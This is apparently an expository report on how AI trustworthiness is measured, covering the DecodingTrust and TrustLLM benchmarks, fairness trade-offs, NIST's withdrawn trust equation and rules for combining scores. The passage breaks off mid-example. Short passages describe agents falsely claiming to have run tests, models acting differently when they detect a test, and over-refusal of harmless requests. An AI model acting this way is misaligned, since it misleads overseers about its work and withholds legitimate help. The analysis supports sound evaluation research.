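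Developers of language models use benchmarks that bundle many such tests together. One of the best known is *DecodingTrust*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), which covers eight areas. To measure toxicity, for example, the researchers had a model continue the same piece of text many times, used an automatic classifier to rate how offensive each continuation was, and looked at the worst ones. The benchmark's public leaderboard puts every result on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and averages the eight. These are the scores of two OpenAI models from early 2023:

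| Area | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | 47 | 41 |
| Rejecting stereotypes | 87 | 77 |
| Robustness to deliberately altered inputs | 57 | 64 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 74 | 88 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 81 | 78 |
| Privacy | 70 | 66 |
| Recognising immoral actions | 86 | 77 |
| Fairness | 78 | 64 |
| **Average** | **72** | **69** |

GPT-4 has a lower average than GPT-3.5, although it was the more capable model. Wang and colleagues found that it usually did better on standard tests but was easier to lead astray with prompts written to make it misbehave. They suggest this may be because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. A hospital whose doctors don't want to make the assistant misbehave might reasonably prefer GPT-4, while a company offering a chatbot to the public might not. Neither can use the average to choose,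 because it combines behaviour towards honest users with behaviour towards hostile ones.

The average also depends on how the researchers divided the list. Three of the eight areas concern robustness, so robustness makes up three eighths of the total. If the three were merged into one score, leaving six areas with equal weight, GPT-3.5's lead would grow from about three points to about six without any change in the models' behaviour.

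*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), another large benchmark, avoids a single total. It ranks 16 models separately on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, which makes each model's weaknesses easier to see. But Huang, Sun and colleagues began with eight principles and left out transparency and accountability because these are so hard to test. Both are on all three official lists. A model could therefore come first in every *TrustLLM* ranking even if its developer kept the training data secret and accepted no responsibility for the model's errors.

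*TrustLLM* also showed that a model can look safe by being unhelpful. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 57% of a set of harmless requests. A benchmark that counted only dangerous answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Similarly, a diagnostic assistant that declined to comment on any scan would never call a tumour benign, but it would not help doctors diagnose anyone.

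Papademas and colleagues propose a different way to turn the EU requirements into numbers. They treat the requirements and their components as nodes in a network and score them with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. They aim to make assessments less subjective than the checklists companies fill in about themselves. The calculation is objective once the network exists, but someone still has to choose the nodes and decide which to link. Two teams that disagreed about how transparency affects accountability could draw different networks and get different scores for the same assistant.

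### Transparency or robustness

*DecodingTrust* has three scores for robustness and none for transparency. Researchers who study the ethics of AI, however, mention transparency more often than robustness when they write about trustworthiness. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics, for the word "trustworthiness" and selected 43 papers that engaged seriously with the idea. Of these, 21 mentioned transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, 12 mentioned accountability and 12 explainability. Only four mentioned robustness, three mentioned safety and three reliability.

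Many researchers who work on robustness publish elsewhere and may never use the word "trustworthiness", so these numbers don't show that researchers in general neglect robustness. Mehrotra and colleagues also see a deeper disagreement. Some papers assume that a system is trustworthy because people can understand how it works, while others assume it is because the system has proved reliable, even if nobody can see inside it. Durán and Pozzi discussed much the same choice between transparency and computational reliabilism as reasons to rely on AI.

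A hospital might have to choose between two AI assistants. One gives reasons for each diagnosis but gets 15% of them wrong. The other gives no reasons and gets 5% wrong, even on scans from unfamiliar scanners. On the first view, the hospital should choose the assistant that gives reasons, and on the second, the more accurate one. More testing could refine the error rates and show whether doctors who see the reasons catch enough mistakes to make up the difference. If they did, both sides could agree. If they didn't, some patients might still feel entitled to know why an AI system diagnosed them with cancer, and no accuracy test could show that they were wrong to feel that way.

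Which properties matter may also depend on what the system is for. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that in criminal justice, a fair procedure matters as well as an accurate result. A defendant has a stronger claim to know the reasons for a sentence than a pilot has to know the reasons for a weather forecast. Mehrotra and colleagues found that existing frameworks give little guidance on how to weigh such demands in a particular situation.

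The review also shows weaknesses in how researchers measure trustworthiness. Several of the papers used questionnaires or counted how often participants agreed with an AI, which measures the people rather than the system. Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly describe any way of verifying or validating their measures. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to put the individual characteristics on a common scale. For example, an assistant's explainability score does not determine how many points it should add to a trustworthiness score.

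They also doubt that companies will disclose their products' faults. If doctors trusted an assistant too much, the company would have to publicise the assistant's faults to correct that trust, and would lose sales as a result. A list of properties therefore protects against deception only if someone other than the seller tests the system, or at least checks the seller's tests.

### Why one kind of fairness can rule out another

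Improving one property on a list can make another worse. According to NIST, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and organisations may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Better engineering might ease some of these conflicts, but one conflict within fairness is mathematical, and engineers can avoid it only in special cases.

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to flag patients who may have a disease. The hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients each. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B have the disease. These proportions are the groups' base rates. In both groups the assistant misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, so both error rates are the same for the two groups.

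| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is ill | 100/550 = 18% | 40/760 = 5% |

A flag means something different in each group. A doctor who sees one can be fairly sure that a patient from Group A is ill, but will be wrong about a third of patients from Group B. Many people would call that unfair, because a prediction should mean the same thing whoever it is about. Researchers call this second kind of fairness calibration. (It is a property of predictions, and different from the match between trust and trustworthiness that has the same name.)

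The hospital could make a flag equally likely to be correct in both groups by cutting the number of healthy Group B patients the assistant wrongly flags from 80 to 20. Then 160 of the 180 flagged patients in Group B would be ill, or 89%, as in Group A. But healthy patients would have a 10% chance of a false alarm in Group A, compared with 2.5% in Group B.

A short calculation shows why the hospital can't have both. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *f* the share of healthy patients the assistant wrongly flags, and *m* the share of ill patients it misses. Then:

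healthy patients per ill patient, among those flagged = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/(1 − *m*)

ill patients per healthy patient, among those not flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *m*/(1 − *f*)

Calibration requires each of these ratios to be the same in both groups. If the error rates *f* and *m* are the same in both groups, the first part of each formula still differs because *p* differs. The ratios can then match only if the second part of each formula is zero, so *f* = 0 and *m* = 0, and the assistant never makes a mistake. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version that covers predictions given as a range of scores as well as simple flags.

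The conflict became famous because of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sets of figures could be correct, because ProPublica was measuring error rates and the company was measuring calibration.

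Better data might show that the recorded base rates were wrong, perhaps because police arrest people in one group more readily than in the other. But if the base rates really differ and prediction is imperfect, someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. That choice probably depends on what happens to the people the system flags. If a flag leads only to a free blood test, false alarms do little harm, and a hospital might care most that doctors can interpret flags correctly. If it leads to surgery or prison, healthy or innocent people have a strong complaint when their group suffers more of the false alarms.

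The official lists leave this choice open. NIST accepts that standards of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It also says that analysing a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it, because that depends on the values involved. So a hospital would learn very little from a certificate that an assistant is "fair" unless the certificate specified which kind of fairness.

### One training method, better and worse scores

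A system can also have one property without another for non-mathematical reasons. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those. One might reasonably expect this training to make a model more trustworthy in general.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024). They trained several small open models on a widely used set of human preferences about which answers were more helpful and less harmful, then measured five aspects of trustworthiness. On average, the models got about 31% better at machine ethics, which here meant recognising immoral actions. But their stereotypical bias rose by about 150%, their truthfulness fell by about 25% and they leaked about 12% more private information. Their toxicity hardly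 changed.

These models, with at most seven billion parameters, were far smaller than today's leading systems, and developers now use more varied training data, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The reason for the mixed results probably still applies, because people choosing between two answers can easily reward one that sounds helpful without noticing that it is false.

How serious the result is depends on how the scores are combined. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests that better ethics can't make up for a model's growing bias. But NIST also tells organisations to balance the characteristics against one another, which suggests that better ethics sometimes can. A developer could therefore cite NIST to justify either withholding such a model or releasing it.

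### What a good score leaves open

An evaluator could avoid combining scores by reporting only one. For example, it could rank AI agents only by how often they cheat on tasks, such as by claiming to have run a test they never ran. Hospitals could then see which agents cheated least, without having to wonder how the evaluator had weighted cheating against privacy.

But readers could easily mistake such a ranking for a ranking by trustworthiness. An agent could do every task honestly and still misread scans or reveal patients' records. A simple rate also treats all cheating alike, although falsely claiming to have tested for a drug interaction is much worse than falsely claiming to have tested the colour of a button. And a low rate can still mean many incidents. An agent that cheated on 1% of 10,000 hospital tasks would cheat on 100 of them.

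Evaluators can also give a system a good rating because of the wrong property. They might rate an assistant as low risk mainly because its capabilities are limited, rather than because its safeguards or training have made it safe.

This reverses the usual role of competence. Mayer and colleagues count ability as a reason to trust someone, and NIST treats being valid and reliable as the foundation for its other characteristics. Here, people are reassured by a lack of ability. A rating of "low risk" doesn't show whether a system is unable to cause harm or is able to but wouldn't. A hospital might feel safe leaving a new assistant unsupervised because it couldn't do much damage if it tried. That would be a sensible reason for confidence today, but not after an update that could make the assistant both better at diagnosis and more dangerous.

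Tests are also weaker if a system can detect that it is being tested. Suppose researchers test whether a language model behaves as its developers intend, and in nearly every case the model's output mentions that this may be a test.

That wouldn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A conscientious doctor may notice an inspector in the room and behave no differently. But if a model does behave differently under observation, its good test results may not predict how it acts in a hospital. To find out, researchers could compare its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. With a model like this one, they would have few cases without suspicion, and those might be unusual in other ways. The model might also have suspected a test in some of them without mentioning it.

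## The equation for trust that NIST drafted and withdrew

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), draft NIST report 8332, gives an equation for how much a particular user trusts a particular AI system. The equation combines measurements of the system with the user's judgements. Stanton and Jensen called it illustrative, but others took it more literally. NIST (2021) invited comments on the draft under a headline announcing a "method for evaluating user trust", and in December 2022 *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (2022) still described the equation as an approach to calculating trust. NIST withdrew the draft a month later. The equation is still worth studying because it is specific enough to calculate with, and the results reveal problems that are hard to see in a list of characteristics.

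### How the equation works

Stanton and Jensen write trust as *T*(*u*, *s*, *a*), the trust of a user *u* in a system *s* in a context *a*. One of their examples is a doctor's trust in a diagnostic system in a critical care unit. They calculate it in five steps:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

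perceived technical trustworthiness = the sum, over nine characteristics, of pertinence × sufficiency

pertinence = the user's rating of a characteristic / the sum of the user's nine ratings

sufficiency = the measured value of a characteristic / the risk in the context

| Symbol | Name | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| *UTP* | User trust potential | How disposed the user is to trust AI, given their personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience |
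| *PST* | Perceived system trustworthiness | How trustworthy the system seems to this user in this context |
| *UX* | User experience | A usability score, based on things like task time, errors and satisfaction |
| *PTT* | Perceived technical trustworthiness | The user's overall judgement of the nine characteristics |
| *q* | Rating | How much the user thinks a characteristic matters here, from 1 to 10 |
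| *p* | Pertinence | The same rating as a share of the total, so that the nine shares add up to 1 |
| *m* | Measured value | How well the system does on the characteristic, as a percentage |
| *r* | Risk | How risky the context is, from 1 to 10 |
| *s* (for each characteristic) | Sufficiency | How good the measured value is for this context |

The nine characteristics are accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. If a system is 90% accurate, its accuracy has a sufficiency of 0.45 in a context with a risk of 2, but only 0.09 in one with a risk of 10.

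The equation gives trust a value between 0 and 1. Stanton and Jensen describe this value as the likelihood that the user will trust the system to do the task, but they warn against taking that description literally, since people don't decide whom to trust by chance.

### The totals for a doctor and a student

Stanton and Jensen apply the equation to two invented users. One is a 56-year-old doctor who is averse to risk and uses a diagnostic system in critical care, where the risk is 10. The other is an adventurous 26-year-old student who uses a music recommender on campus, where the risk is 2. The draft gives all the ratings and measured values, but multiplies them out only for accuracy. Here are the remaining sums:

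| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic system | Adds to total | Student's rating | Music recommender | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
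| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** | | **0.074** | **44** | | **0.288** |

The music recommender scores almost four times as high as the diagnostic system, although the diagnostic system is better on five characteristics and equal on the other four.

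These totals are for perceived technical trustworthiness. Calculating trust would require multiplying them by user experience and user trust potential, and the draft gives no numbers for either. For example, it describes the doctor's personality as "Caring (Risk Averse)" but doesn't score it. Neither factor can be more than 1, though, so the doctor's trust can't be higher than 0.074.

The draft also miscalculates the pertinence of accuracy for the doctor, giving 9/65 as 0.1238 instead of 0.1385. The error has little effect, since the draft's own rounded figures for pertinence give a total of 0.073 instead of 0.074.

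### Should trust fall as risk rises?

The diagnostic system scores lower because Stanton and Jensen divide by risk. Without that step, it would score 0.74 and the music recommender 0.58.

It makes sense to take risk into account, because the same performance can be good enough for one task and not for another. NIST pointed out in its announcement that a listener can skip a bad song, whereas a cancer diagnosis that is only 90% accurate is a serious matter. So it isn't necessarily a mistake to trust the better system less when its task is riskier.

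But this doesn't justify dividing by risk. High stakes matter because errors do more damage, and a perfect system makes no errors. Yet in a context with a risk of 10, a system with 100% on all nine characteristics would score only 0.1. A music recommender could score higher with an average of just over 20%.

Dividing by risk also means that improvements to the system have very little effect on its score. If the developers raised the diagnostic system's accuracy from 90% to 99%, eliminating nine out of ten wrong diagnoses, its score would rise by about 0.001. If they persuaded the doctor to rate the risk as 9 instead of 10, its score would rise by about 0.008. A company could therefore raise its score more by playing down the danger than by improving the product.

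A different formula could account for the stakes without giving a perfect system a low score. It could multiply the error rate by the risk and subtract the result from 1. Accuracy of 90% would then have a sufficiency of 0.8 at a risk of 2 and zero at a risk of 10, while perfect accuracy would have a sufficiency of 1 at any risk. This formula has problems too, since any accuracy below 90% would get a negative score in critical care.

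Another option is to leave risk out of the trust score and compare trust with risk afterwards, as Mayer and colleagues do. Stanton and Jensen describe that approach and agree that trust and risk are distinct, but then make risk part of perceived trustworthiness. If the doctor required a score of 0.95 before depending on a system and the student required 0.4, the doctor would reject the diagnostic system at 0.74 and the student would accept the recommender at 0.58, which is the pattern NIST wanted to explain. The doctor would still accept a perfect diagnostic system.

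Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) develop this idea into a model in *Trust Us*. They define perceived risk as what a person expects to gain or lose without the AI's help, which the person weighs against what they expect to gain or lose with its help. In one of their examples, an accident has blocked every lane of a motorway and a good navigation system suggests leaving at the next exit. The driver's prospects without the system are bad, which is a reason to follow it. Similarly, a doctor with a critically ill patient and no specialist on duty may have more reason to use an imperfect diagnostic system than a doctor who can wait for a second opinion. In the NIST equation, by contrast, a higher risk always means less trust. However, the model is less informative than the equation, because its result is only a decision to trust or not, and Wisniewski and colleagues leave open how people weigh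 the two sides.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether trust in an AI falls as risk rises. The study asked 52 people to diagnose a bone disease in invented creatures made of blocks, with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50. Johnson expected the second group to trust the AI less, but the median trust score was 3.38 in both. The second group took longer to decide and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

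This is only weak evidence against the equation. Both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, the maximum of 5, so the second group may not have felt that the stakes were much higher. The equation fits better with the survey described earlier of acute-care clinicians, fewer of whom trusted AI with critically ill patients than with stable ones. Neither study supports the more specific claim that doubling the risk halves the sufficiency of every characteristic.

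### What a zero costs

The diagnostic system gets 0% for accountability, which the doctor rated 10 out of 10 for importance. Its total is 0.074, and it would have been 0.089 if the system had scored 100% for accountability. That difference of about 0.015 is larger than it sounds, because the highest possible total at this risk is 0.1. Even so, the system keeps more than four fifths of the total it would have had with full accountability.

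Any weighted average allows good scores to make up for a zero in this way. But this equation treats usability differently, because it multiplies the average by user experience. A zero for user experience would reduce trust to zero, however accurate or safe the system was, while a zero for accountability would not. Stanton and Jensen say they chose multiplication for illustration and that researchers need to find out how the two factors are related.

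The equation may also count some things twice. Stanton and Jensen allow the usability score to include the quality of a system's output, which for a diagnostic system partly depends on accuracy. They also acknowledge that people who are generally disposed to trust AI may rate any given system as more trustworthy. If so, their disposition raises both numbers that the equation multiplies.

Converting ratings into shares of the total also hides how much a person cares about the characteristics overall. A doctor who rated all nine characteristics 10 out of 10 would get the same result as one who rated them all 1 out of 10, because each characteristic would have a share of one ninth in both cases.

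Users can also raise the score by lowering their standards. If someone convinced the doctor that accountability hardly mattered, and she changed its importance rating from 10 to 1, the system's total would rise from 0.074 to 0.085. The higher score may accurately describe her new attitude, but using it as a target would reward developers for talking users out of reasonable demands.

### Undefined terms and a missing patient

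The Future of Life Institute (2021), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, told NIST in its comments that the draft never defines the nine characteristics, although the table of contents lists a table of definitions. Without definitions, some of the measured values make little sense, such as a music recommender being 5% safe or having an objectivity of zero.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Understanding "Trustworthy" AI* (2021), a law firm note, drew on earlier NIST documents to fill the gap. In those documents, objectivity can mean that nobody has falsified or corrupted the data, and accountability involves keeping a record of events. But the doctor in the draft rates accountability highly because she will have to take full responsibility for the decision. If NIST measured accountability by the system's record-keeping, the equation would multiply her concern about responsibility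 by a score for something else. Clearer definitions could fix that problem in any formula, though someone would still have to choose between them.

The institute's second objection is that the equation leaves out the patient. Unlike the student, who chooses music for himself, the doctor makes decisions that affect someone else. The institute proposes that user trust potential should take both doctor and patient into account, because some patients trust their doctors less than others do. Including the patient there seems wrong, because a patient may trust the doctor and fear the AI, or the reverse, and a single number for both people would not show this difference. Calculating the patient's trust separately would be clearer, but a hospital would then have to decide what to do when the two results conflicted.

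Finally, the institute recommends adding loyalty, which it defines as how far an AI successfully serves or adopts someone's goals and interests. A diagnostic system loyal to the hospital might keep costs down, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce the doctor's legal liability. The institute argues that the system should be loyal to the patient. Leaving out loyalty is an important omission. Stanton and Jensen summarise Mayer and colleagues' view that trust depends partly on benevolence, but none of Stanton and Jensen's own nine characteristics corresponds to it. A doctor who finds an assistant reliable but doubts that the company behind it puts patients first could not record that doubt under any of the nine.

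However, adding loyalty to the sum would give it little influence on the score. Even if the doctor rated its importance 10 out of 10, a completely loyal system would score 0.077 and a completely disloyal one 0.064, with all other values the same. Most people would want to know about the disloyalty before looking at the rest of the score.

### Trust the user has, or trust the system deserves

In *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life, Os Keyes argues that the equation places trust within a "two-party bubble" of one user and one system. This leaves out companies such as Amazon, whose voice assistant Alexa plays music for users but also collects data about them for the company. Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people who believed voice assistants would work as expected but objected to what Apple and Amazon wanted from them. In the equation, reliability can only increase trust,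 but for such users a more reliable assistant might be a greater threat, because it would collect their data more effectively.

Keyes adds that people whose employers make them use work-tracking software may be "not trusting but trapped". Stanton and Jensen are open to this criticism when they write that people's reliance on voice assistants implies that the assistants "are deemed trustworthy to some degree". The equation itself doesn't include how often people use a system, so it doesn't require treating use as evidence of trust.

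Keyes's main complaint is that NIST measures whether people trust AI without asking whether they should. Stanton and Jensen could reply that this was deliberate. They meant their paper to complement other work on whether systems are trustworthy, and a description of people's trust has to include misplaced trust. But they also hoped that studying trust would help bring about "use and acceptance of this promising technology". A government or company that wants acceptance, and measures success by how trustworthy a system seems, may find it easier to change that impression than to change the system.

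The draft is also unclear about whether the sum should use perceived or measured values. Stanton and Jensen insist that users' perceptions determine trust, but their examples use measured values, such as an accuracy of 90%. If the doctor wrongly believed that the system was 99% accurate, the equation would still use 90% and might underestimate her trust. Using her belief instead would describe her trust better, but anyone could then raise the score by misleading her.

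That worry is realistic for explainability, which the doctor rated 10 out of 10. In response to the draft, VentureBeat (2021) cited an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who found that misleading explanations could persuade people to trust an untrustworthy system. Such explanations can hide a system's use of race or gender by pointing to a correlated factor, such as postcode. Anyone writing a formula for trust faces the same choice between measured facts and users' beliefs. A formula for trustworthiness could use measured facts alone, but it would no longer show how much anyone trusts the system.

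### Open questions and the withdrawal

Stanton and Jensen end the draft with seven research questions:

- What attributes make up user trust potential?
- Which measures of user experience influence trust?
- How do they influence it?
- How should researchers measure pertinence?
- What is the criterion for sufficiency?
- What scale should sufficiency use?
- How should anyone rate risk?

Together, these questions cover every part of the equation except the measured values, for which the draft relied on standards that other groups at NIST were still developing. Experiments could answer some of the questions, such as which measures of user experience influence trust. They could not settle the criterion for sufficiency, because they could show what error rate doctors are willing to accept in a diagnostic system but not whether patients ought to be satisfied with it.

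The choice of risk scale also affects the score. With risk rated from 1 to 10, the equation treats critical care as exactly five times as risky as choosing music on campus, but nothing in the draft supports that ratio. If another team rated the same two contexts 10 and 5, the recommender's score would fall from 0.288 to 0.115, even though neither the system nor the student had changed.

Stanton asked for comments and for experiments to validate the model, and NIST accepted comments until 30 July 2021. According to NIST's *AI User Trust* page, the authors would review all comments before publishing a final version. Instead, NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. The notice gives no reason and lists no replacement. The risk framework that NIST published later that month has no equation for user trust.

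NIST continued to study how to measure trust, but with questionnaires. According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page (NIST now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI"), its researchers asked federal employees and members of the public to imagine using AI systems in various contexts and answer existing questionnaires about trust in automation. The scores mostly related to the causes and effects of trust as theory predicts. NIST published results in 2025 and used the findings to write questions for field tests of AI systems. The findings support using the questionnaires but don't show whether anyone should multiply a trust score by usability or divide it by risk.

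## Why no rule for combining the measures is neutral

NIST's equation averages some measurements and multiplies others, and NIST chose multiplication only for illustration. A plain average looks less arbitrary, but a neutral rule would have to work without any assumption about how much one measure matters compared with another. Whether such a rule is possible depends first on how the measures are related to trust.

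### Effects, ingredients and shared names

A reflective model assumes that trust causes people's answers to a questionnaire. A doctor who trusts an assistant will agree with both "I can trust the system" and "I am confident in the system", just as a fever raises the reading on two thermometers. The answers should correlate, and one item can replace another, so dropping an item loses only some precision. Researchers can also use the data to set the weights, giving more weight to the items that follow the common factor most closely.

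In a formative model, the measures together define the concept. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) gives the example of a company's performance, which researchers might build from productivity, profitability and market share. These need not correlate, since a productive company can lose money, and replacing market share with staff morale would change what "performance" means. Trustworthiness seems closer to this kind of concept. An assistant can easily be accurate but bad at protecting privacy, and neither trait is caused by some hidden quantity of trustworthiness. Correlations therefore can't show how much privacy should count. Weights based on them could even do harm, because they favour measures that correlate with each other, and a privacy test that no other measure predicts may be the only one that reveals a leak.

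*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) suggests asking which way causation runs between the measures and what they measure, whether the measures are interchangeable, and whether the same outside factors are related to all of them. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) distinguishes models in which one underlying quantity has the causal effects from models in which the individual measures have them. Strong correlations between the measures don't settle which kind of model is right. For example, doctors who think an assistant is accurate may usually think it honest too, yet only the belief about honesty may affect whether they type private notes into it.

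Questionnaire scores, agreement rates and accuracy tests are all called measures of trust but have little else in common. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust calibration, combines evidence from people's behaviour with their own ratings. It sets the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, but its formula squares them and rescales the results, so the effective weights are 0.845 and 0.155. If behaviour and ratings are both effects of one underlying trust, experiments could show whether other weights work better. Otherwise, the combined score describes neither the behaviour nor the ratings.

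Benk and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a clinician and a patient discuss an AI's reading of an X-ray. The clinician has some degree of trust in the AI, and the patient has some in the clinician and AI together. They suggest, as one option, measuring trust in every such interaction and combining the results, perhaps with a weighted mean, but they say designers would have to justify the rule for combining them.

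### Three assistants and three winners

A hospital choosing between three diagnostic assistants might compare them on reliability, honesty and user-reported trust. Reliability is the share of diagnoses an assistant gets right. Honesty is how often it admits in tests that it doesn't know something. User-reported trust is its average questionnaire score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Assistant | Reliability | Honesty | User-reported trust | Average | Lowest score | Rivals beaten on most measures |
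|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 2 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | **0.78** | 0.45 | 1 |

C has the highest average score. B wins if the hospital ranks the assistants by their lowest scores. A wins by pairwise majority, which compares two assistants at a time and ranks first the one that scores higher on more measures.

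More testing wouldn't resolve this, because all three rules use the same nine numbers and differ in what counts as important. The average gives equal weight to a point on any measure. The lowest-score rule depends only on each assistant's lowest score. Under pairwise majority, the size of a lead doesn't matter, so A's lead of 0.05 over C on reliability counts as much as C's lead of 0.70 over A on user trust.

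### Putting the scores on one scale

All three measures run from 0 to 1, but their units differ, so equal gains in score need not be equally valuable. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a gain of 0.05 on a legal test need not be the same amount of improvement as a gain of 0.05 on a quantitative test. Here, a gain of 0.05 in reliability means five more correct diagnoses in every hundred, while the same gain in user trust is less than a third of a point on a seven-point questionnaire.

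The spread of scores on each measure also affects the ranking. The assistants differ by at most 0.25 on reliability but by 0.70 on user trust, so user trust has much more influence on which assistant has the highest average, even with equal weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that compare countries, describes several ways to adjust scores before combining them. One is min-max normalisation, which rescales each measure so that the worst assistant scores 0 and the best scores 1. After this adjustment, A averages 0.67, C 0.60 and B 0.36, so A overtakes C.

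But each assistant's score now depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose the hospital adds assistant D, which scores 0.70 on reliability, 0.05 on honesty and 0.30 on user trust. D doesn't beat any of the others on any measure. But its low honesty score widens the range of honesty scores, which raises C's adjusted honesty score from 0 to 0.44. C's average rises to 0.75, which puts C back in first place. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, adding one model can reverse the order of two others for any rule that rescales scores to fit the models being compared.

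### Weights and double counting

Weights are "essentially value judgements", according to the OECD, so weighting every measure equally is a value judgement too. If the hospital gives honesty half the weight and the other measures a quarter each, A scores highest at 0.79, and B and C tie at 0.70.

The hospital could make the same change by accident, through double counting, if it averaged in a second honesty test that gave the same results as the first. Dropping one of any two strongly correlated measures can prevent this, but it can also remove a measure of something different. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two shares might measure the same thing or different things that usually go together, and the OECD advises looking at what measures mean as well as at their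 correlation.

The weights in an average set how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another, though people tend to think they represent importance. If honesty has a weight of 0.50 and user trust 0.25, a 0.2 gain in user trust makes up for a 0.1 loss in honesty. A hospital board could agree that honesty is twice as important as user trust and still refuse that trade.

One method tries to avoid the choice by scoring each candidate with whatever weights suit it best. The OECD calls it the "benefit of the doubt" approach. In this example it would produce a three-way tie, because each assistant comes first under some set of weights. (B needs reliability to have less than 9% of the total.)

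### How much a good score can make up for

C has the highest average because its users' complete trust compensates for its poor honesty. The lowest-score rule allows no such compensation, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) allows some, but less than the average does. The geometric mean still puts C first, with 0.74 to B's 0.70 and A's 0.65, but B would overtake C if C's honesty fell below about 0.38. Under the ordinary average, C would stay first until its honesty fell below 0.30. The geometric mean also gives C's developers more reason to work on honesty, since a small gain there raises the score about twice as much as an equal gain in reliability.

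Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that the lowest-score rule suits measures that depend on one another. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and only 0.41 for factuality. The average is still high, at 0.79, but fluent and coherent text is of little use if it is false. They would let high scores make up more for low ones when the measures can fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish.

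They also compared the two rules on HELM, a set of public leaderboards run by researchers at Stanford. On a leaderboard of 54 models and ten tests, the top five by average and the top five by lowest score had no model in common, although the two full rankings had a correlation of 0.89. The top fives differed partly because the tests' scores were not on comparable scales. The lowest scores consistently came from a translation test that used BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Even good translations score far below 1 on BLEU, so the lowest-score rule came close to ranking the models by translation alone.

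Gilda and Gilda treat their rule as the pessimistic end of a range, with the average in the middle, and don't claim that it is right for every purpose. They ask evaluators to say openly where on that range they stand.

### Arrow's theorem, with measures as voters

The hospital might hope to avoid arguments about scales and weights by using only the order in which each measure puts the assistants. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that such rules have a serious limit. He was writing about how to combine people's preferences, but Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his framework to AI by treating metrics as voters and models as candidates. In those terms, the five conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out are:

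1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every measure puts one system above another, so does the result.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single measure whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two systems in the result depends only on how each measure orders those two.

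Arrow's theorem states that when there are three or more systems, no rule for combining rankings meets all five conditions.

Pairwise majority fails the second. Suppose a new version of B raises its honesty from 0.70 to 0.96, and nothing else changes. The three measures now give these rankings:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A | C | B |
| Honesty | B | A | C |
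| User-reported trust | C | B | A |

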